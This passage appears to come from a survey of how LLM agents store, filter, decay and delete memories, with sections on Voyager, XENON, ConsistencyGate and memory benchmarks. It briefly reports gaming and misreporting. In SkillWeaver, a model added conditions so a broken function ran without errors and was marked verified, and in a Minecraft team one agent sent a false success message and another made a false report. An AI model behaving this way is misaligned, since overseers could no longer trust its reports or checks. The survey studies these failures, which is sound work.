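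Incremental edits don't prevent a slower decline. In the seven-method comparison in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, ACE with GPT-5.4-mini ended 50 points below its best AppWorld score, the largest drop. With Claude Sonnet 5, it ended 10 points below its best.

### A lesson that returns after deletion

Suppose the shop's operator deletes the lesson "The restocking tool is unreliable". For weeks, the agent has been asking a person to fill the shelves, and its logs show a dozen successful restocks by hand and none with the tool. A model that draws lessons from these logs may well write "Restock by hand". This is error reproduction, and Wang and colleagues break one round of it into three probabilities:

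$$\Pr(\text{a faulty lesson returns in this way}) = q\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here *q* is the chance that the logs behind a new lesson include one from a run in which the agent had read a faulty lesson that was later deleted. α is the chance that the new lesson is faulty too if the logs include such a run, and η is the chance that the agent then stores it. With invented values of 30 percent for *q*, 20 percent for α and 50 percent for η, a faulty lesson returns in 3 percent of updates. If those values stayed the same and updates were independent, the chance of at least one return in 30 updates would be about 60 percent. An operator can reduce any of the three. For example, excluding logs from runs that used the deleted lesson makes *q* zero.

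Their own remedy, Anti-Persistence, stores no lessons. The agent keeps its logs and their outcomes. For each new task, it retrieves similar logs and either reads them directly or has the model write advice from them, depending on what worked before on similar tasks. It discards the advice afterwards, but an old mistake can still influence new advice through the logs.

The table shows success on new tasks after ten rounds of 50 training tasks, averaged over three runs.

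| Model | Benchmark | No memory | Logs | Lessons | Logs and lessons | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3% | 41.6% | 42.7% | 33.3% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | WebShop | 33.3% | 45.3% | 37.3% | 35.3% | 46.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | ScienceWorld | 9.4% | 20.0% | 18.9% | 7.2% | 30.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4% | 84.4% | 84.7% | 81.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0% | 50.7% | 38.3% | 47.0% | 54.0% |
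| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ScienceWorld | 27.2% | 43.8% | 34.0% | 36.3% | 52.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | ALFWorld | 72.7% | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.3% | 97.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | WebShop | 43.3% | 48.0% | 45.3% | 51.3% | 53.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | ScienceWorld | 44.2% | 51.7% | 46.7% | 56.3% | 54.1% |
| Average | | 40.6% | 53.5% | 49.0% | 49.3% | 59.9% |

Stored lessons did better than no memory in every row, but adding them to the logs usually gave worse results than the logs alone. False lessons may not be the only reason. On ScienceWorld, Llama made about one model call per task with logs and lessons, compared with five with logs alone, so it seems to have stopped almost immediately.

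The most direct test of storage compared an agent that kept the advice it wrote for each task with one that discarded it. Discarding the advice raised Llama's success rate from 26.7 to 54.7 percent on ALFWorld and from 34.0 to 46.3 percent on WebShop. Qwen's success rate rose by 3.3 and 6.7 percentage points, respectively.

These results show that storing lessons can do harm, but not that error reproduction causes the harm. To look for error reproduction, Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents' success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where they retrieved it. They then traced which older lessons the agent had read in the runs that produced each new lesson. In most of the six settings, new lessons were more likely to be flagged if at least one of those older lessons was flagged, and the largest gap was 55 points.

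This is only an association. If an agent retrieves a family of lessons mainly on hard tasks, they may all be flagged even if none is wrong. The analysis also doesn't check whether a new lesson repeats the old lesson's error, and the paper doesn't report how many lessons each group contains.

A separate experiment tested the first step in the loop, where a wrong lesson affects the agent's behaviour. On 30 AppWorld tasks, Qwen succeeded 40 percent of the time with correct lessons, 20 percent with incorrect ones and 23 percent with none. The lessons stayed fixed, so the experiment could not show an error returning. A stronger test would plant a wrong lesson, delete it after some tasks, and check whether the model writes it again from the logs.

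### The case for lessons

An agent with a growing collection of logs has to choose which ones to read, and retrieving more is not always better. On ALFWorld, Qwen with Anti-Persistence succeeded 96.0 percent of the time when it retrieved five logs per task and 91.3 percent when it retrieved ten.

Logs also transfer poorly to different work. *MemCollab* (2026) explains that a log mixes what the task required with the habits of the agent that did it. *Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer by giving a programming agent only memories from other benchmarks. Averaged over six benchmarks, the agent solved 52.3 percent of tasks without memory, 53.4 percent with logs of commands and results, and 56.0 percent with general lessons. On two of the benchmarks, it did worse with logs than without memory. Most of the benefit came from working habits, such as inspecting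 the files first and testing the result. However, the agent wrote each lesson once and never revised it, so the result supports using lessons but is not evidence for rewriting them.

On familiar kinds of work, agents more often do better with logs than with lessons. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, giving the agent every log beat the best lesson method in seven of ten combinations of model and benchmark. Lessons did better in the other three, including AppWorld with Claude Haiku 4.5, where they scored 74 percent against 66 percent for logs. The AppWorld logs were summaries of single attempts, so a model had already done some of the selecting. This may help explain why Zhang and colleagues found the opposite with full demonstrations, which averaged 46.0 percent on AppWorld against 59.4 percent for an ACE playbook. Full demonstrations take up more space,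 so fewer fit in the context window.

Lessons may be more useful for training a model than as stored text. In *Procedural Memory Distillation* (2026), a model learns from its memory by changing its parameters. Adding lessons to the raw experience improved the model's results in biology, chemistry and physics.

Other designs keep lessons as text but make them harder to store or to apply widely. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (2026) has two models each attempt a task twice. A third model compares the four attempts and proposes lessons, including when each applies. The program stores a lesson only if both of the first two models approve it. *RIZZ* (2026) keeps separate playbooks for different families of tasks and requires evidence from several families before a rule applies to all of them. In the shop, a rule learned from the canned goods supplier would then apply to other suppliers only after their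 deliveries had also supported it.

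## Tested code and untested text in Minecraft agents

An agent usually saves a lesson written in words without testing it. If the shop agent saved its restocking routine as a program instead, it could run the program and see whether the cans reached the shelf. The best-known agent that works this way is Voyager, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built with GPT-4. It plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather raw materials and make better and better tools from them.

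### How Voyager stores a skill

Voyager learns one skill at a time:

1. GPT-4 proposes a task that suits the agent's situation, such as crafting a stone shovel.
2. A search of the library returns the five most relevant skills.
3. GPT-4 writes a program for the task, which can call those skills.
4. The agent runs the program in the game and collects error messages and progress reports, for example that it needs two more planks.
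5. Another instance of GPT-4, the critic, reads the task and the agent's state after the run, and decides whether the program succeeded. If it did not, the critic suggests a remedy and GPT-4 rewrites the program, for up to four rounds in all.
6. If the critic accepts the program, GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the code. The library stores the code under the embedding of that description.

This is vector retrieval again, except that the search compares descriptions and returns code. The right skill ranked first in 80.2 percent of 309 test searches and in the top five in 96.5 percent.

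Running the code keeps some factual errors out of the library. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", which does not exist. The game returned an error, and GPT-4 changed the program to make a wooden axe. An acacia axe would have looked plausible in a written lesson.

### What a successful run doesn't prove

The critic is given only the agent's state after a program runs. Its instructions count a full hunger bar as proof that the agent ate, and rotten flesh as proof that it killed a zombie. The critic isn't given the agent's earlier inventory, so a program could pass because of items the agent already had. In the shop, a restocking program would pass if the shelf had been full all along. The critic can also reject a program that works. It sometimes failed to recognize string as a sign that the agent had beaten a spider.

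A skill can also depend on conditions that happened to hold during the test. One published example, `craftWoodenPlanks`, checks the inventory for a log and records its wood type. If there is no log, the program mines one but doesn't check again, so it tries to craft planks without a recorded wood type and fails. The agent presumably had a log when the critic approved the skill. A second attempt would work because the mined log is now in the inventory, so the fault is easy to mistake for bad luck.

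A skill's description and messages can be false even if its code runs. Another published skill finds a certain stone below height zero, then calls a general mining function. In the simplified version given to GPT-4, this function takes matching stones at any height within 32 blocks and gives no warning if it finds too few. The skill then reports that it has mined ten below height zero. GPT-3.5 writes the skill's description from the code alone, and no step compares the description with what the program did.

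The published procedure adds skills but never retests or removes them. Even a careful critic would let in some faulty ones. Let *w* be the share of programs that really work, *b* the chance that the critic accepts a working program, and *a* the chance that it accepts a faulty one. The share of accepted programs that are faulty is

$$\frac{(1-w)\,a}{(1-w)\,a + w\,b}$$

With invented values of 60 percent for *w*, 95 percent for *b* and 10 percent for *a*, this comes to 6.6 percent. If faults are independent, a new skill that calls five stored ones has a 29 percent chance of relying on at least one faulty skill. The agent also runs the new skill before storing it, but this exposes only faults that show up in its current location and with its current inventory.

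### Removing the critic and the library

When Wang and colleagues removed the critic, the agent discovered 73 percent fewer kinds of items. Keeping faulty skills out of the library may explain only part of this drop. Without a critic, the agent spent four rounds on every task, even if its first program had worked. In the test's 160 rounds, it could therefore attempt only about 40 tasks, whereas the full version found 63 kinds of items. The comparison doesn't include a count of the faulty skills in either library.

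To test the library itself, the team put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory. The table shows the average number of rounds in successful attempts, out of three per task.

| Task | Without the library | With the library |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 36 (2 of 3 succeeded) | 19 |
| Golden sword | 30 | 18 |
| Lava bucket | 27 | 21 |
| Compass | 26 | 18 |

The library helped less with simple tasks. In the original world, the agent made its first stone tool after 11 rounds with the library and 9 without it. It made its first iron tool after 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it. It made a diamond tool in one of three runs with the library and in none without it.

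The team also gave the library to another agent, AutoGPT, which had failed all four tasks in the table. With the library, AutoGPT completed three of them at least once. A library can therefore help an agent that didn't write it, but any faults in the code would transfer too.

### Plans that worked once

Other Minecraft agents store plans. The agent in *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) saves its list of actions when it reaches a goal, and a language model later summarizes several lists for the same goal. Each list has worked in the game, but the summary hasn't been tested. *JARVIS-1* (2023) also stores plans that succeeded, along with what the agent saw at the time, so that it can search for plans from similar situations.

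Success shows that a plan worked as a whole, but not that every step was necessary. If the shop agent needlessly restarted its computer before restocking the shelf, the saved plan would still include the restart.

### Correcting recipes by trying them

A false recipe can block many tasks. An agent that is wrong about how to make a stone pickaxe can't mine iron, so it can't make anything that needs iron. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft*. Their agent, XENON, starts with recipes guessed by a small language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Only 23 percent of the guesses had the right ingredients, and 8 percent also had the right quantities. Some guesses included items that don't exist in the game.

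XENON stores these guesses without checking them and corrects them through play. For each item, it counts how often mining, crafting and smelting have succeeded (*S*) and failed (*F*), and it rules out an action when

$$F \geq S + 2$$

If an action fails twice for an item the agent has never obtained, XENON rules out that action. After six failures, it has ruled out all three actions and concludes that the recipe is wrong. It then discards the recipe and tries the ingredients of similarly named items it has already obtained. When it crafts or smelts the item, it records the ingredients that disappeared from its inventory.

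Language models are poor at making such corrections themselves. For example, Qwen predicted that an iron nugget needs iron ore and a crafting table. It repeated this prediction even when given the failed attempt and correct recipes for similar items.

Lee and colleagues also made the agent's initial knowledge less accurate by changing the rules of a text version of the game. They replaced ingredients at random, changed which action an item requires, or did both. At the strongest setting, the agent's initial knowledge was enough to make 9 of the goal items, down from 16. The table shows the percentage of 67 recipes that the agent had right after 3,000 steps, for each way of correcting its recipes and its choice of actions.

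| Recipes corrected by | Actions corrected by | Original rules | New ingredients | New actions | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XENON's rules | XENON's rules | 97 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| XENON's rules | Language model | 93 | 93 | 12 | 12 |
| XENON's rules | Nothing | 84 | 84 | 12 | 12 |
| Language model | XENON's rules | 57 | 30 | 57 | 29 |
| Nothing | XENON's rules | 53 | 13 | 53 | 13 |

The language model helped somewhat with new ingredients but not with new actions. When seven items changed halfway through a run, XENON's rules also allowed it to relearn all seven. However, the researchers told it which items had changed, whereas an agent with an outdated note usually has to discover this for itself.

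DECKARD, an earlier agent, also replaces a guess after a success, but it doesn't revise a guess that keeps failing, so it can get stuck like the shop agent that treats its restocking tool as broken. In two other versions of the game, DECKARD and an agent that used its language model to revise recipes each got about 40 percent of the recipes right. According to Lee and colleagues, the agent ADAM can't correct a wrong choice of action, and Optimus-1 relies on its language model to do so.

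Even XENON can learn something false from a success. When it first mines a material, it records the best pickaxe it is carrying as a requirement. If it has an iron pickaxe when it first mines coal, it will record that coal requires one, although a wooden pickaxe is enough.

Failures can mislead XENON too, because an agent with the right recipe may still fail to gather the ingredients. With a capable program controlling the character, XENON got about 90 percent of the recipes right, but with a clumsier one it got about 60 percent. The clumsier program also prevented it from learning any recipe that uses redstone, a mineral found deep underground. With that program, XENON completed 54 percent of its goals using the recipes it had learned and 79 percent when the researchers supplied the correct ones. For redstone items, the figures were 0 and 75 percent.

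### Faulty skills in newer libraries

Agents outside Minecraft also keep skill libraries now, and some of their tests have passed faulty skills. *SkillWeaver* (2025), which builds libraries for agents that use websites, marked a function as verified if it ran without an error. One function was supposed to change a product's stock but couldn't find the right fields on the page. The language model added conditions that skipped the failing steps, so the function ran without errors even when it didn't change the stock.

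*SkillCraft* (2026) also checks what a program returns. It rejects a skill if more than half the output fields are unknown, empty or zero, but a program that returned plausible wrong values would pass. The survey *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a stricter check in ASPIRE, a system for robots. Before a repair enters the shared library, a new agent must reproduce the repair's success on the original task. This makes a lucky pass less likely, though it doesn't show that the repair works on other tasks.

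*Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) follows a faulty skill from task to task. The skill consists of instructions, reference material and test scripts for building servers that let agents use an application. On one task, the agent's server saved a document through one database connection and searched for it through another. On a second task, the server passed the agent's own test, which never checked whether it shut down when its input ended. Both faults recurred on a third task. After a repair to the skill, the servers worked on all three tasks. This is only one worked example, but the fact that the repair removed the faults is good evidence that the skill had caused them.

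Faults can also pass between skills. *SkillOps* (2026) points out that if one skill produces malformed output, a correct skill that uses that output will fail, so the error appears in the correct skill instead of the faulty one. It proposes giving each skill a check on its own output. Testing skills one at a time may still not be enough. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed a test on their own, yet every pair interfered when a model had to use both in one call. The researchers had trained these skills into the model's parameters, so the result only suggests that code libraries may have the same problem.

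*SkillSpec* (2026) notes that a capable agent may also hide a fault in a skill by working around it. The task then succeeds and the skill seems sound, but a weaker agent that copied the library might fail. Working code can also become outdated. A maintenance check in *SimSkill* (2026), a system for traffic simulations, found one skill that used an obsolete setting and another that contradicted itself about when a method was reliable.

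Better retrieval would prevent few of these failures. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined 125 failures caused by skills. Many of the skills were written guidance with examples. In 86 cases, the skill was on the right topic but led the agent to get part of the task wrong, often because the agent treated an example or a default value as a requirement. Only two failures came from skills that didn't apply to the task.

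### Where Minecraft agents stand in 2026

Voyager's best result in 2023 was a diamond tool. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) reports that four agents defeated the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent, without human help. They played on the Easy setting, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and won after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

These agents could reuse a program without approval from a separate critic. Their instructions were to verify the result of each action, try new tools on short tasks before trusting them, and record lessons in a shared memory. Nineteen minutes into the run, one agent warned the others about a quirk in the crafting software. All four agents later included a helper function with the fix, in a total of 655 programs, and a faulty helper could have spread just as widely.

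The agents did catch some false reports. One agent's program sent a false success message, which the agent retracted two minutes later. The agent blamed an "unguarded script branch", meaning the program sent the message without checking the result, as Voyager's mining skill does. One second after burning to death, another agent reported that it was bringing back twelve units of blaze powder, and a teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes.

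Faldor and colleagues describe a single run and did not compare it with a team that had no shared memory. The run shows that agents can now finish the game with code and notes they wrote themselves, but not how many false notes they kept or how much those notes slowed them down.

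## Filters, decay and deletion

A Minecraft agent can test its code by running it, but most notes can't be tested this way. A memory program can still limit the damage from false notes by checking notes before it stores them. It can also delete notes later if they are old, rarely read or unhelpful.

### Agents imitate the cases they retrieve

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on three agents that save finished tasks as examples for later ones. One agent writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies attacks on a network of smart devices. For each new task, the health-records agent retrieves four similar examples, the driving agent one and the network agent three. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini.

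The agents started with 100 to 180 cases and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks. The table shows how often they succeeded with four kinds of store.

| What the store takes in | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every attempt | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Attempts that a language model approves | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
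| Attempts that match the right answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

Storing every attempt was worse than storing nothing new, though for the network agent the difference was only three cases in 1,200. All three agents did best when only correct attempts were stored. This filter stands in for a careful human reviewer, since a working agent doesn't have the right answers to check against.

A filter can help even if it lets in many mistakes. For health-records attempts, the language model's approval meant only that the agent had signalled it was finished. The store took in 1,781 attempts, but the agent answered about 750 questions correctly, so more than 1,000 of the stored attempts must have been wrong. The agent still did nearly twice as well as with the fixed store. It had many more cases to choose from, and a wrong case may do less harm when the agent also retrieves right ones.

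Xiong and colleagues found that the more a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output. They call this "experience-following", and they also saw it when the driving agent used GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. The correlation alone doesn't prove imitation, because similar tasks often have similar right answers.

A second comparison is better evidence. The team gave the driving agent the same retrieved cases with the path in each corrected, and it immediately did better. Its lead over the agent with uncorrected cases kept growing both when the store accepted every attempt and when it accepted only those a model approved. With the strictly filtered store, the lead shrank and eventually disappeared.

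*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examines tasks that an agent consistently solved without memory but failed with it. In 52 percent of these failures, the agent failed because it followed a stored item, most often a wrong one.

### How one mistake breeds copies

Suppose the agent retrieves a wrong case *r* times before it leaves the store, imitates the mistake with probability *i*, and stores the result with probability *a*. On average, the case then produces

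$$r \times i \times a$$

new wrong cases. With invented values of 5 retrievals and a 60 percent chance of imitation, a store that takes in everything gains three copies. Each copy can produce three more, as long as enough similar tasks come up.

Filters lower *a*. A filter that stops 70 percent of the copies reduces the average to 0.9, so the mistake tends to die out, but only after an average of nine further copies (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ and so on). Deletion lowers *r*, and deleting the case after two retrievals as well would reduce this total to about 0.6.

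### Checking a fact against its source

ConsistencyGate, the filter that Zhang and Li propose, checks each new fact against its source before storing it. It gives a language model the fact and the source five times, each time prompting it to rate from 0 to 1 how strongly the source supports the fact. It stores the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

Half the facts in the tests were true and half were false, usually because one detail had been changed. The counts below are calculated from the rates reported for Qwen2.5-32B.

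| Source of the facts | True facts stored | False facts stored | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short invented texts | 1,000 of 1,000 | about 12 of 1,000 | 1.2% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 29 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Shorter conversations about the speakers (MSC) | 38 of 41 | 22 of 41 | 36.7% |

Zhang and Li treat the result on invented texts as an upper limit, because those texts were unambiguous and the same model had generated them. On the conversations, more than a third of what the gate stored was still false. If the gate let in copied mistakes at the same rates, the wrong case in the example above would produce 0.9 copies at the LoCoMo rate and 1.6 at the MSC rate.

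The gate also rejected 42 percent of the true facts from LoCoMo, many of them because they were only implied or were spread over several turns, and the gate's prompt requires explicit support. For example, if a supplier writes that a van leaves on Monday and the trip takes two days, the gate might reject the note "Order 17 should arrive on Wednesday". Three other models rejected between 32 and 48 percent of the true facts.

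Answer accuracy in this test doesn't reflect the loss, because the researchers had already put the true facts into memory. On unaltered LoCoMo conversations, the gate lowered the answer score from 0.271 to 0.267 for Qwen and from 0.239 to 0.202 for Llama 4 Scout.

A gate can also reinforce errors when most of the memory is already false, as Chen and colleagues found with their simpler majority gate. ConsistencyGate may share this weakness, since it searched the memory for supporting context in the conversation tests. It may also fail to block a repeated error when the source is the agent's own statement. For example, if the agent reads the false note and tells a customer that order 17 has arrived, that conversation fully supports storing the claim again.

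### Deleting by frequency and by usefulness

Xiong and colleagues also tested two deletion rules. The frequency rule removed cases that the agent had rarely or never retrieved in the last 200 or 300 tasks. The usefulness rule waited until the agent had retrieved a case about five times, then removed it if the agent had done badly on the tasks it retrieved the case for. The same judge that filtered new cases also scored these tasks. The table shows success rates, with the final number of stored cases in brackets.

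| Agent and judge | No deletion | Frequency rule | Usefulness rule | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records, language model | 31.4% (1,881) | 30.3% (379) | 32.0% (1,818) | 29.5% (377) |
| Driving, language model | 37.0% (1,161) | 36.4% (426) | 34.0% (1,019) | 35.6% (372) |
| Network attacks, language model | 60.7% (1,083) | 59.6% (163) | 53.1% (1,115) | 53.8% (160) |
| Health records, right answers | 38.9% (1,012) | 39.0% (302) | 42.7% (784) | 42.9% (248) |
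| Driving, right answers | 50.9% (1,178) | 50.9% (467) | 51.8% (846) | 49.8% (323) |
| Network attacks, right answers | 63.3% (860) | 61.8% (148) | 67.7% (755) | 63.5% (82) |

The paper's formula for combining the rules would delete a case only if both rules applied, but the small stores in the last column suggest that the program deleted a case if either rule applied.

The frequency rule made the stores 60 to 85 percent smaller and changed success by at most 1.5 percentage points. It saves space well, but it can't stop an error that the agent is using. It deletes a case that the agent hasn't retrieved for 200 tasks, which hasn't influenced any of them, and keeps a wrong case that the agent retrieves every day.

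The usefulness rule can remove an error that an agent retrieves often, but its results depend on how good the judge is. When the judge knew the right answers, the rule raised success for all three agents. When the judge was a language model, the rule raised success slightly for the health-records agent but lowered it by 3 points for the driving agent and almost 8 for the network agent. Xiong and colleagues explain that a poor judge sometimes removes helpful cases.

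Replacing the judge with a better model may not be enough. Asadolahi and colleagues found that stronger models, models from other families and panels of judges tended to overrate the same stored mistakes as the agent that made them. They argue that a judge has to make different errors from the agent, for example because it runs the code or looks up the fact.

Removing false entries does not fully explain even the gains with right answers, since the filter had let in only attempts that passed the same check. For the health-records agent, the deleted cases looked relevant, but the agent's outputs on the new tasks differed from the stored outputs. Xiong and colleagues call this "misaligned experience replay". In the 2026 version of their paper, they describe later tasks as free quality labels for stored cases. These labels are imprecise, because if the health-records agent retrieves one wrong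 case and three right ones and then fails, the failure counts against all four.

### Why a popular error doesn't fade

Many memory programs let entries fade gradually. Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, based their rule on the forgetting curve of the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

*R* is how much of a memory entry remains, *t* is the time since the agent last recalled it, and *S* is its strength. *S* starts at 1. Each time the agent recalls the entry, *S* goes up by 1 and *t* returns to zero. Zhong and colleagues designed the rule to make an AI companion seem more natural, not to remove errors, and they call it exploratory and highly simplified.

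They don't specify a unit of time or a point at which an entry disappears. *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices* (2026) counts *t* in days and deletes an entry when *R* falls below a threshold, although its tests never simulated the passing of time. With a threshold of 0.1, an entry survives for

$$t = S \ln(1/0.1) \approx 2.3\,S$$

days after the agent last recalled it.

Suppose the shop agent stores the false note "The restocking tool is broken" and reads it every morning for 30 days. It also stores a true note, "Restocking failed on Tuesday because order 17 had not come", which it reads once. If reading a note keeps it from fading, a daily check for faded entries can delete the true note and keep the false one.

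| Note | Strength *S* | *R* five days after the last reading | Deleted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, read on 30 days | 31 | 0.85 | 72 days unread |
| True, read once | 2 | 0.08 | 5 days unread |
| True, never read | 1 | 0.01 | 3 days unread |

In the first week, the program deletes the true note, which could have exposed the error. The false note would survive for more than two months after the agent stopped reading it. Changing the threshold wouldn't fix this, because the false note would still last about 15 times as long as the true note, which the agent read once.

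A rule that strengthens an entry each time an agent reads it can preserve false entries, because the agent reads entries that match the topic, whether or not they are true. A safer rule would strengthen an entry only after something outside the memory had confirmed it, such as a successful attempt to use the tool the entry describes.

Other rules combine several signals. *FadeMem* (2026) bases the speed of decay on relevance, frequency of access and timing, and uses a language model to resolve conflicts. It reduced storage by 45 percent and improved retrieval on three sets of long conversations. These results don't show whether it forgets false entries faster than true ones. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) warns that deleting the least recently used entries can remove knowledge that an agent rarely uses but needs to make correct decisions.

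### When forgetting corrects an error

Deletion by age removes the oldest entries, however often the agent reads them. This removes a frequently read error, but not copies the agent has written more recently. If the agent restates the error before each copy expires, the error stays in memory indefinitely.

Forgetting works best when the agent can learn the truth again. If the program deletes "The restocking tool is broken", the agent may try the tool and find that it works. However, if it deletes the only record of Wednesday's delivery, the agent can still count the cans in the stockroom but can't work out when they arrived or how long the supplier took.

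Let *p* be the chance that an entry is false, *L*<sub>false</sub> the loss from keeping it if it is false, and *L*<sub>missing</sub> the loss from deleting it if it is true. Deletion pays if

$$p > \frac{L_{\text{missing}}}{L_{\text{false}} + L_{\text{missing}}}$$

Suppose a false belief about the tool would cost the shop $40 in extra labour, while forgetting a true warning would cost $1 for one failed attempt. The program should then delete the note if it has more than a 2.4 percent chance of being false. If believing a false delivery date and forgetting a true one would each cost $40, the program should delete the date only if it is more likely false than true. Rules based on age and readings don't account for either loss.

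Unlike an append-only store, a store that deletes entries can lose its last true one. If the agent then repeats the remaining entries, the store stays false until new outside evidence arrives.

However, deletion keeps the memory store small, so each checked entry has more effect. Chen and colleagues conclude from their equations that forgetting should therefore remain effective in long runs, but they didn't test this.

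### Measuring both losses

Vinayaka (2026), in *When Should LLM Agents Forget?*, measured the harm from dropping true facts as well as from keeping outdated ones. Each question came with about ten stored statements, which a program labelled as current or outdated. The program then either dropped the statements labelled outdated or kept them all and showed the labels. Vinayaka replaced some of the correct labels with random wrong ones and compared both methods with keeping every statement unlabelled. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, which answered 62 percent of 204 questions correctly when given every statement without labels.

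| Correct labels | Needed facts dropped by mistake | Change in accuracy from dropping | Change from keeping all with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | +18 points | +16 points |
| 89% | 5% | +11 | +9 |
| 83% | 9% | +7 | +5 |
| 74% | 17% | +2 | −2 |
| 61% | 26% | −10 | −12 |
| 55% | 28% | −12 | −12 |

Wrong labels did about as much harm when the model could still read every statement. In an earlier run of the same test, dropping statements led to an 18-point loss at the lowest accuracy, so the exact losses are uncertain. Two Claude models showed the same reversal. The point at which dropping stopped helping ranged from 67 to 76 percent correct labels, depending on the model.

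Vinayaka then tested the two kinds of mistake separately, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and 150 questions. With 20 percent of the relevant labels changed, dropping still gained 18 points if the mistakes kept outdated facts, but only 5 points if they removed current ones. With 40 percent changed, it gained 11 points if the mistakes kept outdated facts and lost 3 points if they removed current ones. Removing a current fact therefore did more harm than keeping an outdated one.

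Each of these mistakes affected only one answer, because the program dropped facts from the prompt but kept them in the store. Permanently deleting a fact would affect every later answer that needed it.

Overall label accuracy is also a poor guide to whether deletion is safe. A simple rule-based program labelled 81 percent of the statements correctly, but dropping facts based on its labels didn't help GPT-4o-mini. The effect depended on which labels were wrong. Vinayaka recommends testing deletion on questions like those the agent will face. A program that chose between dropping and keeping after such a test scored 65.5 percent on new questions, against 64.1 percent for always dropping and 56.9 percent for always keeping.

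*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) tested three models on questions that required information from memory, giving them a correct memory, a distorted one or none. Compared with the correct memory, distortion raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points and removal by 93 to nearly 100 points. The kinds of failure may differ, though, because a model without the memory can admit that it doesn't know, and an agent can look for the missing information. When ordinary retrieval returned invalid memories, two of the models gave false information at least 96 percent of the time.

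### What deletion leaves behind

Deleting an entry often leaves its copies in place. *Always-On Agents* finds that most systems with a forgetting feature only lower an entry's rank, so the right query can still retrieve it. Systems that let a user delete an entry usually don't remove its content from the summaries written from it. In the shop, deleting "Order 17 has arrived" would not remove the sentence about Monday's arrival from the weekly summary.

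*The Agent That Reads Its Own Diary* (2026) describes a similar problem at a two-person calligraphy business that runs about a dozen AI agents. Each agent read its own notes at the start of every session. After the owners emptied one agent's main notes file, they found that another file it loaded had grown into a journal of 144 past sessions. Emptying a file could also delete lasting lessons, so the owners now move those elsewhere first and rely on version control to recover old text. This account covers one business and includes no controlled test of whether the agents made fewer mistakes.

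An archive makes a wrong deletion reversible, but someone has to notice that something is missing. *StateWise* tries to repair records instead of deleting them. Before a programming agent acts, the program changes or removes one record at a time to find those that affect the plan. It checks those records against the current state of the project or asks the developer, then corrects any that are wrong and keeps the old versions with the evidence. In test cases with corrupted records, the agent acted correctly 93 percent of the time with StateWise and 39 percent without it. The method works only if the program can look up the correct fact or ask someone who knows it.

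## Benchmarks of memory updating and self-correction

LongMemEval, MemoryAgentBench and HaluMem are the three best-known benchmarks that test whether a new fact replaces an old one. All three state the new fact in the text, so they are easier than a long run in which the agent has to find out for itself that a note is wrong.

### LongMemEval

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) contains 500 questions about conversations between a user and an assistant. One type, the knowledge-update question, asks about a fact that changed during the conversations and that the user mentioned only in passing. In an invented example, a user asks how to insure a Honda and months later asks about winter tyres for the Toyota that replaced it. The question is which car the user drives now. The shorter version of the test surrounds the relevant sessions with about 115,000 tokens of other conversation,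 and the longer version with 1.5 million.

GPT-4o grades the answers. On knowledge-update questions, it accepts an answer that mentions the old value, as long as the answer gives the new value as current. For example, "You had a Honda, but now you drive a Toyota" would pass. This rule is fair to the assistant, but the score can't show whether the memory itself marks the Honda as outdated.

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 87 percent of the questions correctly when it read only the relevant sessions and 61 percent when it read all of the shorter history. ChatGPT's memory feature, tested with GPT-4o on 97 questions and much shorter histories, scored 58 percent. The feature usually recorded a fact as soon as the user mentioned it, but often altered the fact later while compressing its memory.

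*Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems ranged from 68 to 85 percent by May 2026, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. These scores can't be used to rank the systems, because a better model raises any memory system's score. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares several systems running on the same two models. Fan, Liu and colleagues also built one memory system, StateMem, themselves.

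| Memory | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the context window | 55.0% | 66.6% |
| StateMem | 58.0% | 65.6% |
| Mem0 | 56.6% | 59.4% |
| A-Mem | 52.0% | 51.0% |
| MemoryOS | 8.0% | 7.2% |
| LightMem | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| None | 6.2% | 5.6% |

LightMem did no better in this test than an agent without memory, although it was the best existing system in *STALE*. Such a large gap may come from how the team connected LightMem to the test rather than from its design.

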